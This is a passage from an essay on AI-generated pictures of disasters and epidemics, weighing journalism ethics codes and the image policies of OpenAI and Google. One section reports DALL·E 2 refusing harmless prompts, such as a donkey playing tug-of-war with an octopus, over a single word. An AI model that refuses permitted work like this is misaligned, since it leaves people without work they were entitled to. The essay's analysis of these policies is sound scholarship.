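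There is no good evidence that a synthetic picture caused any of this. A Congolese fact-checker told Nehring and Sittig that rumours in rural Congo tend to begin in conversation and reach social media afterwards. Some miners said a ghost coffin had brought Ebola. Health authorities and established news media dominated a sample of about 30,000 posts on X about the outbreak in May.

Putterman (2026), in *Ebola outbreak*, reports that epidemiologist Céline Gounder found 640 Ebola videos with more than 68 million views in total in the first 48 hours. A separate search for terms such as "ebola bioweapon" and "ebola cure" found 50 videos with 2.6 million views. The smaller figure is somewhat reassuring, but that search would have missed false videos that didn't use those terms, and neither search separated AI-generated videos from the rest.

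The picture that best shows the danger is a real one of people in protective suits entering a room while a woman behind them wears only a white coat. Social media users said it proved the Ebola outbreak was staged, since nobody would stand there unprotected if the virus were real. Corriere del Ticino's *La pericolosa disinformazione sull'epidemia di Ebola* (2026) explains that the picture came from footage of a 2018 hospital drill in Germany. The news programme Tagesschau had reused the footage in a report on an American patient and had clearly marked it as archive material. Gounder's *The Ebola Disinformation Playbook Activated in Under 12 Hours* lists a similar argument, that a cameraman without protective clothing proves the scene is fake, but the cameraman was not in direct contact with patients.

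A charity that illustrates the outbreak with a generated ward gives doubters a much stronger case than this, because the broadcaster could at least name the hospital and the drill. Generators can easily leave a nurse's wrists bare or put a visitor on the wrong side of a barrier, and a doubter who pointed this out would be correct that the scene never happened. In a province where so many people already doubt the disease, saving money on a picture does not justify giving them that evidence, even if the charity meant well and described the epidemic accurately in the text.

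Pictures of epidemics can also do more harm than pictures of storms to the people they resemble, because neighbours may avoid someone they associate with a disease but not someone whose house flooded. *Myths and truths about Ebola disease (Bundibugyo virus)*, from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, describes patients' fears about what happens inside treatment centres and their worry that a word on a medical form implies blame. A generated picture of a terrified patient among faceless figures in protective suits could confirm those fears without showing any real centre. Photographs of a real ward, with the staff named, would do more to address them.

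Even background details can amount to health advice. The bodies of people who die of Ebola can remain highly infectious, so burial teams ask mourners not to wash or touch the dead. A generator asked for a moving funeral scene may well show relatives with their hands on the body, because many funerals look like that. Viewers who see the picture on a health charity's page could reasonably conclude that touching the body is safe.

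AI can still be used to explain an outbreak. Nehring and Sittig's own report has infographics made with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, with a credit under each. One lists seven recurring false stories about epidemics, including that the disease isn't real and that the authorities are hiding a simple cure. An error in such a chart could mislead people, but a doctor can check every word before publication, and nobody will mistake the chart for a photograph of a Congolese patient.

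## Which rules of journalism apply to image generators?

Journalists have codes of ethics for covering disasters, and many of the rules concern photographs. Photographers may not stage a scene, for example, and may intrude on mourners only for a very good reason. These rules were written for photographers who are at the scene. Whether a rule also suits an image generator depends on why journalists adopted it and whether that reason still applies when no one was there with a camera.

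### Who has to follow them

The most detailed rules for pictures come from the National Press Photographers Association (NPPA) in the US, which has a code of ethics and additional rules on staging and editing for its Best of Photojournalism contest. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies pictures to outlets around the world, sets out its staff standards for each medium in *Telling the Story*.

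The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), also American, has a shorter code that fits on a newsroom poster. Its members approved a revision in early October 2026, the first in 12 years, with 93% in favour, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). AI was a large part of the reason for the revision, but the committee left the term out of the draft it published in August to keep the code from dating quickly, according to CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026). Noveck (2026), in *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*, quotes a new line in the draft that makes journalists "ethically responsible for their work, regardless of tools and technologies used".

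On that principle, the duties in a code fall on people, not software. For a synthetic picture of Church Street under water, those people are the user who asks for it, whoever publishes it and the model maker who decided what the generator would produce. SPJ's code is voluntary and doesn't define who counts as a journalist. Chris Vaccaro, then SPJ's president, told CJR that it could apply to "everybody creating content". But most people who type a prompt have never read the code, so in practice a rule will affect them only if the model maker builds it into the product.

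The maker of an image generator has some responsibility for what people will believe, because the generator supplies much of the detail that makes a picture believable. When a user asks for a flood on a named street, the generator adds the half-sunk cars, the reflections and sometimes, as NewsGuard found, the name of a real person whom the prompt did not name. A model maker could object that nobody expects a pencil manufacturer to enforce the SPJ code, but someone drawing with a pencil has to supply all of those details themselves.

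| Rule | Reason for it | Does it carry over to a generator? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricate and stage nothing | Viewers assume that the event produced the picture | Altered: an invented scene must not look like a photograph of a real event |
| Don't alter the content of a photograph | An edit can spoil a record that people rely on | Unchanged, whenever a user uploads a real photograph |
| Label re-creations | Viewers can then judge what they are looking at | Altered: the label has to stay with the file |
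| Don't let a generic picture pass for the event in the story | Viewers will take it for a report | Unchanged, but only a publisher can apply it |
| Verify before publishing | Neither speed nor technology excuses an error | Altered: the check falls to the user and the publisher |
| Show victims respect and avoid stereotypes | They did not choose the publicity | Unchanged |
| Intrude on grief only when the public needs to see | The picture may be worth the pain it causes | Altered: the limit stays, but the exception rarely applies |
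| Take special care with children | They live longest with the result and can't judge it | Unchanged, and easy to follow, since no real child needs to appear |
| Correct errors openly | People who saw the error should learn of it | Altered: publishers correct pictures, and model makers correct the generator |
| Don't pay subjects or influence events | A photographer's presence and interests can distort the news | Not at all |

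### Fabrication and staging

AP forbids its journalists to fabricate anything in words, photographs, graphics, sound or video, or to stage or re-enact events for the camera. Photographers who enter NPPA's contest may not add or move objects in a scene, tell people what to wear, or ask them to repeat something they did earlier. If a photographer puts a teddy bear on the rubble of a house, the bear and the rubble are both real, but the viewer is misled into thinking the photographer found them that way.

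Applied literally, the ban on adding objects would prohibit every generated image, because a generator adds every object in the picture. That would include the council's illustration of a one-metre flood, which misleads nobody. The reason for the ban applies only to pictures that people might take for records of real events.

AP's rule for graphics is a better model. Its designers may combine parts of photographs, but the result must clearly look like a graphic, not a photograph. NPPA similarly lets photographers construct a portrait if the caption identifies it as one and it doesn't look like a naturally occurring event. Both rules require the picture itself to look constructed, so an accurate caption is not enough. The Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which Reporters Without Borders and its partners published in 2023, likewise asks news outlets not to use AI-generated content that mimics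 recordings of real events. By this standard, an image generator may show Church Street under water in a watercolour, but not in a picture that looks like a phone photo, even with a careful caption.

A rule that depends on the caption fails as soon as someone copies the file without it. The San Francisco flood video, for example, had an AI label on TikTok but none on X. This is a reason to restrict images that look like phone photos, even though a resident deciding whether to buy flood barriers might learn more from one than from a watercolour.

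Another of AP's rules for graphics is harder for a generator to follow. Designers may not "project, surmise or estimate", and may draw only what they know. A designer who maps a flood can leave a street blank if nobody has reported from it, but a photorealistic picture has to show something everywhere. The user may know only that the water reached one metre. The generator still fills in which windows broke, how many cars floated off and whether anyone was on the roofs, and viewers can't tell these guesses from the known depth.

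AP photographs also carry a dateline, which must give the place where the pictured events occurred. A synthetic picture of a flood in Tewkesbury has no truthful dateline, even if the town did flood that day.

### Pictures that could be from anywhere

AP tells staff to avoid generic photographs that readers could mistake for pictures of the event being reported. A typical example is a stock photograph of an ambulance beside a report of a local crash.

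The best-known case involving synthetic pictures came in November 2023, when the Australian news site Crikey reported that Adobe Stock, a marketplace for licensed images, was selling AI-generated pictures of the war in Gaza. Adobe Stock labeled them as AI-generated, but some small websites published a picture of smoke rising over a city without that label. Adobe later barred contributors from giving AI-generated pictures titles that implied they showed real newsworthy events.

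The change makes a hurried picture editor less likely to find a fake when searching for the name of a war. But it applies only to titles, so the same plume of smoke could be sold as "city in ruins", and a website could still put it above a report from Gaza. Because Adobe can't see that page and the website's editor can, the duty to avoid generic pictures has to stay with publishers.

### Altering a real photograph

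When AP switched to digital pictures in 1990, its photo chief, Vincent Alabiso, wrote in a memo to staff, "Simply put, The Associated Press does not alter photographs." Nieman Reports reproduces the memo. The National Press Photographers Association (NPPA) also calls altering the editorial content of a photograph "in any degree" a breach of ethics. Its statement appears in *Guidelines for Digital Manipulation*, published by RTDNA, an American association of broadcast journalists.

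AP still applies the rule strictly. Photographers may crop, remove dust and make normal adjustments to colour, but they may not blur a background or remove red-eye. The agency extended the ban to generative AI. In *Standards around generative AI*, Barrett tells staff not to use it to add or remove any element. World Press Photo, which runs a leading international contest, disqualifies entries made with "generative fill", a tool that paints new objects into a picture, according to AI Directory's *World Press Photo bans AI-generated images, tightens editing rules*.

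This rule needs no adjustment for generators that edit uploaded pictures. The photograph was a record before the user uploaded it, and people will go on treating it as one. Schonauer (2026) reports in *Follow-Up* that in January 2026 the White House posted a digitally altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a protester arrested in Minneapolis, and that NPPA issued a warning about governments manipulating photographs. Although the White House has never signed up to NPPA's code, people look at an official picture of an arrest for the same reason they look at a news photograph, to find out what happened.

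Sharpening is a harder case because the person doing it may want a more accurate picture. Suppose a bystander's video of a shooting shows a blurred man with something dark in his hand. Conventional sharpening increases the contrast along edges already in the file. An AI enhancer works more like a generator. It has learned from many pictures what sharp objects look like, and it fills in plausible detail. It may turn the dark patch into a phone or a pistol, neither of which the camera recorded. The sharper image looks like better evidence than the blur, but it contains no more information about the object.

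NPPA's contest rules already treat sharpening as manipulation if it significantly alters content by "obscuring, enhancing or diminishing" parts of the picture. If a frame is too blurred to show what a man was holding, a newspaper that follows these rules would publish the blurred frame and say that nobody can identify the object. Faces call for even more caution, because an enhancer that invents a nose and a jaw may make the person look like someone who wasn't there.

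An investigator might still find an enhanced frame useful as a hint about where to look. Barrett's general rule for AP is to treat anything from a generative tool as "unvetted source material", like a tip from a stranger. Under that rule, the investigator would need a second video or a witness before saying anything about a pistol.

### Labels on re-creations

The codes differ on re-enactments. AP bans them, while NPPA's contest allows film-makers to re-create past events if they clearly mark the scenes. In its 2014 code, which the October revision replaced, SPJ told journalists to "clearly label illustrations and re-enactments".

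The disagreement probably reflects how the work reaches people. A documentary usually arrives whole, with its captions and narration, so a label at the start of a scene is enough. AP sends single pictures and clips to clients, who crop them, write their own headlines and put them on pages that AP never sees. A generator's output is much closer to the agency picture than to the documentary, because it is a single file without context that the recipient can put anywhere. That is a reason for model makers to start from AP's stricter rule and to make any label part of the file, although such labels may not survive copying.

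The *Statement of Principles* from Writing With Light, a group of photographers and organisations formed in response to image generators, takes a position between the two. It allows departures from its principles if a caption, credit or icon explains them, and objects to publishing a photorealistic synthetic image while pretending that it is "an actual photograph". Under that wording, the wrong is the pretence, so an openly labelled synthetic photograph of a flood would be acceptable. This is fair to the person who made the picture, but does less for people who receive later copies, which may no longer carry the label.

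### Checking and correcting

Verification depends on contact with the world, which a generator lacks. SPJ's *Code* (2024), a web edition of the 2014 text, tells journalists to verify information before releasing it and to use original sources. A publisher can check a report of a flood on Church Street by phoning someone who lives there. A generator with search grounding could only look for existing reports. In the first hour it might find none, even if the water was already over the kerb, or it might find a false post and illustrate it.

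AP staff must call a correction a correction, not a "clarification" or a "minor edit". If a photograph has the wrong caption, they resend it with the right one and mark it as a correction. If the picture itself breaks the rules, agencies issue a "kill order", which stops its distribution at once, according to The Conversation's *How news organisations decide whether a photo is too edited*.

Agencies can do this because they know their clients, but a model maker seldom knows where its pictures end up. Google could withdraw its Google Earth tool, but not the screenshots that users had already posted. So whoever publishes a synthetic picture as news has to correct it where readers saw it. A model maker that learns its generator is producing convincing fakes of a current disaster has to change what the generator will produce.

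### Victims and children

Under the NPPA's code, photographers should treat everyone they photograph with respect and dignity, and show compassion to victims of crime or tragedy. The same duty applies to generated images. Arsen Ostrovsky deserved as much respect from whoever put his face into a fake scene as from the photographers who approached him on Bondi Beach. If the victims in a picture are invented, no particular person is owed that respect, but the code's warning against stereotyping individuals and groups still applies. The codes that aid organisations follow include the same warning.

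Journalists take extra care with children because a child can't foresee what a picture will mean years later and has longer to live with it. When the militant group Boko Haram released video of the schoolgirls it had kidnapped in Nigeria in 2014, AP used images from it but none detailed enough to identify particular girls. In Poynter's *Why AP isn't showing closeups of kidnapped girls in Nigeria*, the agency's standards editor, Tom Kent, said its practice was to use "the minimum necessary for news purposes". The Online News Association's *Children* asks journalists to consider whether they need a parent's permission to interview a child, and whether an emergency changes the answer.

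AP had to decide how much to blur the girls, since too much blurring would have made the video less informative. People who generate images don't face this tradeoff. Viewers learn nothing more from an invented kidnapping scene if the girls in it have the faces of real captives, so there is no need to use any real captive's face. The same applies to survivors of sexual assault, whom AP generally doesn't identify unless they have identified themselves.

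The NPPA's rule on grief is the most important one here. Photographers should leave people who are mourning in private alone unless the public's need to see the picture is "overriding and justifiable". A photographer can intrude first by turning up at the graveside and again when the family sees the picture in print. A generator avoids the first intrusion, but it can also show moments that no photographer could have reached, such as the last minute inside a flooded car, and relatives who see the picture have no way of knowing which parts are true.

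### What excuses an intrusive picture?

One of the most famous photographs of the twentieth century shows nine-year-old Phan Thi Kim Phuc running naked and badly burned down a road in South Vietnam after a napalm attack on her village in June 1972. Few pictures are more intrusive, and under any code an editor would need a very strong reason to print it. Editors had one, because it showed the public what napalm did to a child on that road that day. In 2025 photojournalists argued publicly about who had taken the photograph, but neither side doubted what it showed.

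That defence depends on the picture being evidence of what happened. Publishing a picture of someone's suffering harms them or their family, and the codes allow that harm when the public learns something it needs to know about the event. A generated picture isn't a record of the event, so it can't provide that knowledge. Publishing a synthetic picture of a real person's suffering therefore does much the same harm without the benefit that normally excuses it.

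Photographers' organisations describe photographs as records. Writing With Light calls journalistic photographs "recordings of the visible" that must fairly represent what the photographer witnessed, and NPPA's older statement refers to preserving images as a matter of historical record. These organisations have an interest in saying that cameras are special, but the point doesn't depend on their word, because a photograph contains things that nobody chose to put there. Charles Arthur could check the picture of piled-up cars in Valencia because a bar's sign happened to be in the frame, and historians can find a uniform or a shadow that the photographer never noticed. Someone who studied a synthetic picture just as closely would learn about the prompt, the reference pictures and the training data.

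The photograph of Kim Phuc mattered because it moved people, and they were responding to something that had happened to her. A synthetic picture can move people too, and editors do choose pictures partly for their emotional force. But if a synthetic picture shows the drowned resident of Tewkesbury pressing her hand against a car window, viewers are responding to an invented gesture. A real photograph of her at a birthday party, next to an accurate account of how she died, could move them just as much without inventing anything.

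A more serious reply concerns events that nobody could photograph. Tijerino's *Photojournalists call for new ethical guidelines to address changing media landscape* describes how American journalists have been losing access. In October 2025, around 50 reporters handed in their Pentagon badges rather than accept new restrictions on their work. Tanya Habjouqa, a documentary photographer, told Tijerino that photographers respond with "a more creative documentary approach". She pointed to Debi Cornwall's 2017 book about Guantánamo Bay, which uses conceptual images. If a government keeps cameras out of a prison, it may seem perverse to reject a realistic picture of what former prisoners say happened inside.

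But a prison without cameras is also where a government can most easily exploit a fake. It can truthfully say that the picture is synthetic, as the Colombian police could have said of Amnesty's, and no photograph exists to counter its denial. Former prisoners' words are evidence, and so is a drawing that they have checked and corrected. Making the scene look like a photograph adds the one claim everyone knows is false, which is that a camera recorded it.

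The argument rules out the defence that "the public needed to see it", but it does not condemn every synthetic picture. The council's illustration of a flooded street shows nobody recognisable, so it harms no victim and needs no justification. When a family commissions a picture of its own dead relative, as Joaquin Oliver's parents did, the people who would suffer much of the harm have accepted it. Pictures can also be justified on grounds other than evidence, and anyone who wants to show a real person's death with a generator has to find such a ground.

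### Drawings, courtroom sketches and films

Newspapers print drawings of terrible events, and few people think this wrongs anyone. Because drawings are also made without a camera, the argument from evidence might seem to rule them out too.

Some drawings, however, are evidence. In courts that ban cameras, an artist watches the hearing and draws the defendant. In England and Wales the law forbids even drawing inside the courtroom, so artists leave and draw from memory. The sketch may be a poor likeness, but it is an eyewitness account, and other people in the room can say whether the defendant really wept. A generator that produced a photorealistic image from the transcript would have to invent the defendant's expression, and invented remorse or contempt could influence what the public thinks of him.

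Most editorial drawings are comments on events, not evidence of them. A cartoonist in London who draws a flood in Nepal hasn't witnessed it, so the drawing is no more a record of the flood than a generated image is. Readers can tell this from the pen strokes, so the drawing doesn't need a record's accuracy. But a cartoon of a recognisable drowned woman might hurt her son as much as a synthetic photograph would. The comparison with drawings therefore supports using realistic style to judge whether a generated image is deceptive, but not whether it could hurt the bereaved.

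Films are the hardest comparison because directors have always re-enacted murders and disasters, often without the families' consent, and audiences largely accept it. An actor's performance is no more evidence of what happened than a generated clip is. But the actor has a different face from the victim, so the audience can always see that it is a performance, and the filmmakers put their names on the film and answer for its accuracy. An anonymous clip with the victim's own face and voice lacks that visible difference, and no named person answers for its accuracy.

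Without those differences, most of the objection disappears. If a film-maker used a generator to make a visibly stylised account of the Tewkesbury flood, with invented faces, a named director and scenes taken from the inquest, it would be hard to say why it was worse than a television drama. Some viewers would dislike it because AI made it, but that objection is about taste or artists' livelihoods, which the codes on truthful pictures barely cover.

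Investigators' reconstructions go further, because they can teach people something new. An animator who works out from several videos where each person stood during a shooting may reveal that a witness could not have seen it. The animator can give a reason for each figure's position, as AP's rule for graphics requires. A generator could help to draw the final images, provided that people could still tell which details came from the videos and which the generator added to fill the frame. This is easy with plain grey figures but almost impossible with photorealistic ones.

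### What newsrooms do

In practice, news organisations mostly agree with the argument from evidence. AP's first guidance on generative AI, which Poynter (2023) reported that August, committed the agency not to distribute AI-generated images "suspected or proven to be false depictions of reality". That wording alone could allow pictures such as the synthetic one of the house in Nuwakot, since a very similar house really had survived the flood. AP's older ban on fabrication rules them out, because it covers how a picture is made as well as whether the story is true.

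The Associated Press revised its guidance in July 2026. According to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), staff may use AI for early research, translation, transcription, summaries, headlines and similar tasks, and a journalist must review everything it produces. All the uses that MediaPost lists involve words. This is a sensible place to draw the line, because an editor can check a translation against the original but has no original to check when AI generates an image of an invented flood.

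Other newsrooms have more freedom. The Poynter Institute, which trains journalists, warns in its model policy that visual generative AI exposes newsrooms to "the most risk in regards to audience trust". Poynter (2025) advises them to prefer human coverage where possible, put accuracy before aesthetics and not manipulate real people and events. It lets each newsroom decide whether to ban AI images or allow some with disclosure.

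Picture editors seem warier than that policy requires. Thomson, Thomas and Matich interviewed 20 photo editors at 16 news organisations for a study published in 2024, and misinformation was among the editors' main worries. More recently, Ruthie Hauge, photo director of The Cap Times in Madison, Wisconsin, told Tijerino that she saw no place for AI images "in photojournalism at all". Hauge is only one editor at a local paper, and the study's interviews predate today's generators. Better generators would probably not have reassured the editors, though, because more convincing fakes make misinformation worse.

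Commentators disagree about whether the old codes are adequate. An essay from the University of Georgia argues that NPPA's code is broad enough to forbid generative images, but urges news organisations to say so explicitly and publicly. Tijerino thinks the code is outdated and leaves photographers without guidance now that AI images can be indistinguishable from theirs. Both have a point. A photographer who reads the ban on manipulation can hardly believe that generating the whole picture is acceptable, but the code gives much less guidance on what an editor should do with a picture sent in by a stranger.

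Barrett's guidance for AP tells staff to try to identify the original source, run a reverse image search and look for similar reports from trusted media. If they have any doubt about the material, they should not use it. This last instruction matters most, because a reverse image search can't expose a newly generated picture. But an editor who had followed it after the 2025 Afghan earthquake would have had fewer pictures to publish than the British outlets that ran probably synthetic ones.

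AP makes one exception to its ban. It may distribute an AI-generated image that is itself the subject of a story, with a clear label in the caption. This is consistent with the argument from evidence, because the 2023 picture of smoke beside the Pentagon is good evidence of what people were sharing that morning, even though it is worthless as evidence of an explosion. Readers who see it labelled may also recognise it the next time.

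The exception is harder to justify when the fake degrades a real person. A newspaper that reprints the fake image of Ostrovsky having blood applied to his face helps expose a lie about him, but also shows the image to people who had never seen it. For hateful images, AP tells staff that a brief description in the text is often enough. That would usually work here too, since readers could recognise the image from the words "a fake image that shows him smiling while a make-up artist applies blood".

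## What do the makers of image and video generators forbid?

A newspaper's rules bind only its own staff. Someone else who asks an image generator for a picture of Church Street under water has usually agreed only to the terms of the company that runs it. OpenAI and Google both forbid deception and some uses of a real person's likeness. Neither company's general terms have a specific clause about pictures of real disasters, attacks or epidemics, so whether such a picture is allowed depends largely on what the user intends to do with it.

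### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using the company's products for harassment, defamation or "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". They also forbid using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The latest revision did not change these rules. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists changes on training rival models, protecting teenagers and working with national security agencies, but none on images.

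The likeness rule applies only when consent is missing and viewers could be confused. It would cover a realistic picture that puts a neighbour on the roof of a car. It probably wouldn't cover a watercolour of the same neighbour, or a video like the ones of Renée Good joking about her own death, which few viewers would believe. The ban on harassment might cover either. The dead can't consent, and OpenAI has no clause on whether a relative can consent for them. On a strict reading, nobody may make a realistic picture of a dead person, even one the family asked for.

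OpenAI's documents are not quite consistent on real places and events. In its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI says that convincing deepfakes of them violate its usage policies. It used the same wording for the previous version in April 2026, so it is not a slip. But the usage policies mention neither places nor events, and the nearest rule is the one against deceit. Someone who read the policies before making a realistic picture of a flood could reasonably conclude that it was allowed as long as they did not intend to deceive anyone.

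OpenAI's advice for image and video users was stricter in places. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), dated 22 July, forbids users from editing a picture of any real individual without that person's explicit consent. Taken literally, this would stop a Tewkesbury resident from brightening a flood photograph with a neighbour in it. The same guidance forbids using the tools to mislead people, which includes hiding the use of AI. Cropping out an AI label before posting would therefore break the rules even if the original image or video complied with them.

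OpenAI's most detailed rules on real people were for its video generator, Sora. *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026) required anyone who uploaded a photograph of other people to attest that those people had consented. OpenAI tried to block public figures unless they had opted in, and it moderated pictures of children more strictly. Its policies were also stricter than those for still images, because video with sound is more realistic. The rules had no clause on news events. The attestation is also weak protection against hoaxes, since someone willing to fake footage of a flood would presumably lie about consent too.

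The next day OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) explains that Sora used a lot of scarce computing power and that its research team would turn to simulating the world for robotics, so fakes were not the stated reason. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* schedules the API to close on 24 September. The pause on depicting Martin Luther King Jr. and the right of estates to object were Sora rules, and OpenAI's general usage policies have no equivalent.

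### Google

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids impersonating an individual "(living or dead)" without disclosure in order to deceive. This protects against a false record of what someone said or did, but does little for grieving relatives. The TikTok clips of James Bulger would probably not break this rule, because hardly anyone would believe a murdered toddler was narrating his own death.

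Four of Google's five examples of misleading activity include the phrase "in order to deceive". Judging users by intent is fair to satirists and town planners, but a generator can't reliably detect intent, because a planner and a hoaxer can use the same words to request a realistic depiction of Church Street under a metre of water.

Google also allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, and where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Google said this 2024 rewrite simplified its rules without introducing new policies, and it mentioned journalism as a use it might allow. Photojournalists might find these exceptions odd, since a documentary setting is where viewers are most likely to mistake a synthetic picture for a record of real events. The documentary exception makes more sense for film-makers who re-create a scene and label it, as NPPA's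 contest rules allow.

Google has separate guidelines for what the Gemini app should produce, whatever the user intends. It does not want Gemini to depict gratuitous violence, "whether real or fictional", or to generate factual inaccuracies that could cause significant harm to someone's health, safety or finances. Of all these rules, the one on inaccuracies comes closest to covering a false disaster picture. A fake wave approaching a real Japanese town during a tsunami alert is inaccurate and could plausibly get somebody hurt. Applying the rule is harder, because Gemini would need reliable information about whether the wave was real, and in the first hour of an emergency it might not have it.

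### From banned subjects to specific harms

OpenAI used to ban whole subjects. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026) reproduces the content policy of 20 July 2022 for DALL·E 2, the first widely available generator of near-photographic pictures from text. Under the heading "Deception", OpenAI barred "major conspiracies or events related to major ongoing geopolitical events". Under "Public and personal health", it barred "the treatment, prevention, diagnosis, or transmission of diseases" and pictures of people with health problems. The policy also banned protests, violent acts, the suffering of others and negative stereotypes.

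Amnesty's picture of Colombian police dragging a protester away would have broken at least two of these rules. A generated image of an Ebola ward would have broken the rule on health, but so would a poster about hand-washing or Nehring and Sittig's chart of false stories about epidemics. No rule covered natural disasters, so an image of an empty flooded street was acceptable unless a moderator decided that it could cause harm.

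OpenAI was partly concerned about trust in images generally. According to a passage in the AI Incident Database, the company said in 2022 that, without enough guardrails, DALL·E 2 could produce a wide range of deceptive content and affect how people perceive "the authenticity of content more generally". For the first two months, OpenAI did not let testers share realistic faces at all because it feared fakes of celebrities and politicians.

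In June 2022 OpenAI allowed faces of people who don't exist, once it believed it could block public figures. The Decoder (2022) pointed out that a picture can have social impact without showing anyone famous, and gave the example of invented children in a war zone, which the rule on deception would probably have barred. The hurricane picture of the girl with the puppy confirmed this point two years later, although the 2022 rule might not have covered it because a hurricane isn't a geopolitical event.

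The bans also led to refusals of harmless requests. *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022) reports that DALL·E 2 refused to draw a donkey playing tug-of-war with an octopus, probably because of the word "war". A writer for the Mozilla Foundation had a prompt about environmental degradation refused and could not work out whether it had counted as political, deceptive or violent, since the message only suggested trying another prompt. These are anecdotes, and nobody published a rate of mistaken refusals, but they show that a filter for banned subjects can react to a word regardless of what the picture would show.

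DALL·E 3, released in 2023, still relied heavily on refusals. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists safeguards that included ChatGPT declining to write prompts on sensitive topics, classifiers that screened users' messages, and blocklists.

The larger change came in March 2025, when OpenAI built a new image generator into ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote that the company was moving from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. She wrote that employees of an AI company should not decide what everyone else may create, and that it is easy to overlook the good that is lost when a company refuses too much. Better technical controls had also made more selective refusals possible. The new policy let public figures opt out of being depicted, and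 it no longer banned swastikas outright, because they have educational uses.

Competition may have been another reason. The Decoder noted that Elon Musk's company xAI restricted image generation less, which may have put pressure on OpenAI. GZERO Media's *What the Grok is going on?* reported that when xAI added an image tool to its chatbot Grok, users quickly made pictures such as one of Barack Obama threatening Joe Biden with a knife.

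Jang's argument is convincing for the hand-washing poster but less so for realistic scenes of an ongoing disaster, because the benefits Jang describes, such as humour, delight and small creative ideas, seldom depend on strangers mistaking the picture for a photograph. None of Jang's examples concerns disasters or private people caught up in the news. An opt-out list also does little to protect people who have died, such as the resident who drowned.

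The change was riskier because users got looser rules and more realistic images at the same time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), published the same week, acknowledged that photorealistic output and the ability to transform uploaded pictures brought new risks. UTS (2025), an Australian university, argued that a tool that was easier to use, more powerful and less censored all at once would worsen fears about deepfakes. OpenAI could fairly reply that its filters had also improved.

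| | DALL·E 2 (July 2022) | OpenAI (November 2026) | Google (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real events | No major ongoing geopolitical events | No clause in the usage policies, but the system card treats convincing deepfakes of events as violations | No clause, but Gemini should avoid inaccuracies that could cause serious harm |
| Real people | No public figures, and no uploads of people without consent | No likeness without consent where it could confuse viewers | No undisclosed impersonation in order to deceive |
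| The dead | No clause | No clause | The impersonation rule covers them |
| Graphic harm | No violent acts or suffering | No use for violence or terrorism, and filters for gore | No gratuitous violence, real or fictional |
| Deception | No conspiracies, and users had to disclose the AI | No deceit, fraud or impersonation | No fraud, and no passing off AI work as purely human |
| Provenance signal | Users had to credit OpenAI | Content Credentials and SynthID | SynthID |

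In 2022, a moderator could tell from the prompt alone that someone had asked for a banned subject such as disease. Now that the rules have moved away from banning subjects, much of the judgement depends on consequences, and moderators have to predict whether an image will deceive anyone, usually before it has a caption.

### Where other makers draw the line

Companies restrict different subjects. *SafeVision* (2025), a paper on a filter for unsafe images, compiled rules from several of them. Adobe, which makes the Firefly generator, bars the promotion of self-harm, while Runway, which makes video generators, bars the depiction or promotion of cruelty to animals. The paper also lists Chinese generators among those that restrict political content. Such a restriction could block some disaster pictures, because floods and earthquakes often lead to arguments about the government. It would apply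 whether or not a picture was true, so it could block political cartoons as well as hoaxes.

Written rules are also a poor guide to what a generator will refuse. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports an audit that gave the same prompts to several generators. All of them except Midjourney refused a prompt about anorexia. Stable Diffusion 3, an open-weight model, refused more of the prompts in the group that included anorexia than OpenAI's DALL·E 3 did, even though OpenAI's guidelines explicitly covered those subjects. Only DALL·E 3 refused any of the 13 prompts about politics and ideologies. All these products have changed since, so the results are weak evidence of how Midjourney behaves today, but they are a good reason to test generators instead of trusting their terms.

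### Google Earth's one-day image generator

NPR made its image of a flooded Capitol with Google Earth's "create image" button, which was powered by Nano Banana 2 and launched on 30 July 2026. Google suggested using the button to visualise history or plan a property development.

Reporters from the news agency AFP tried the tool the next day and got images of an explosion in Paris, a bomb crater in Russia, a nuclear site in Iran, an Islamic State training ground in Syria and floods across Bangladesh, according to The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026). They also got a suspicious warehouse of vans in Georgia, a US state that President Trump has falsely accused of election fraud. *Google 'rolls back' controversial Google Earth AI feature* (Combs, 2026) reports that Van Ess, the researcher who first raised the alarm, inserted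 a nuclear reactor that doesn't exist.

GeoConfirmed, a group of volunteers who verify pictures from wars, said it had already seen other users add military positions and relabel buildings as schools. Falsely labeling a building as a school matters in a war because an army that bombs a school may have committed a crime. GeoConfirmed and the Centre for Information Resilience in London both asked Google to reconsider. The centre's director, Ross Burley, warned that trust built over decades could be "irrevocably damaged overnight".

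Google at first defended itself by saying that every image carried a SynthID watermark and that its policy forbade misinformation. On 31 July it withdrew the button. A spokesperson said that professionals had found useful purposes for the feature, but that people were sharing screenshots that appeared to violate the policy. The spokesperson said Google would work on "stronger guardrails" before bringing it back.

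The rule against misinformation was in force throughout, but it didn't stop the generator from depicting a bomb crater when AFP asked for one. It did give Google a reason to object to the screenshots afterwards.

Withdrawing the button also did not remove Nano Banana 2 from Google's other products, where a user can still ask for a satellite view of a crater. The Google Earth version was worse because its pictures started from accurate imagery of the exact place, so the roads and rooftops would match if a checker compared them with a map. The pictures also came from a source that people trust. Van Ess wrote that "Google spent 20 years building the reference the world checks against," and Google agreed in its own statement that people "uniquely trust" the product.

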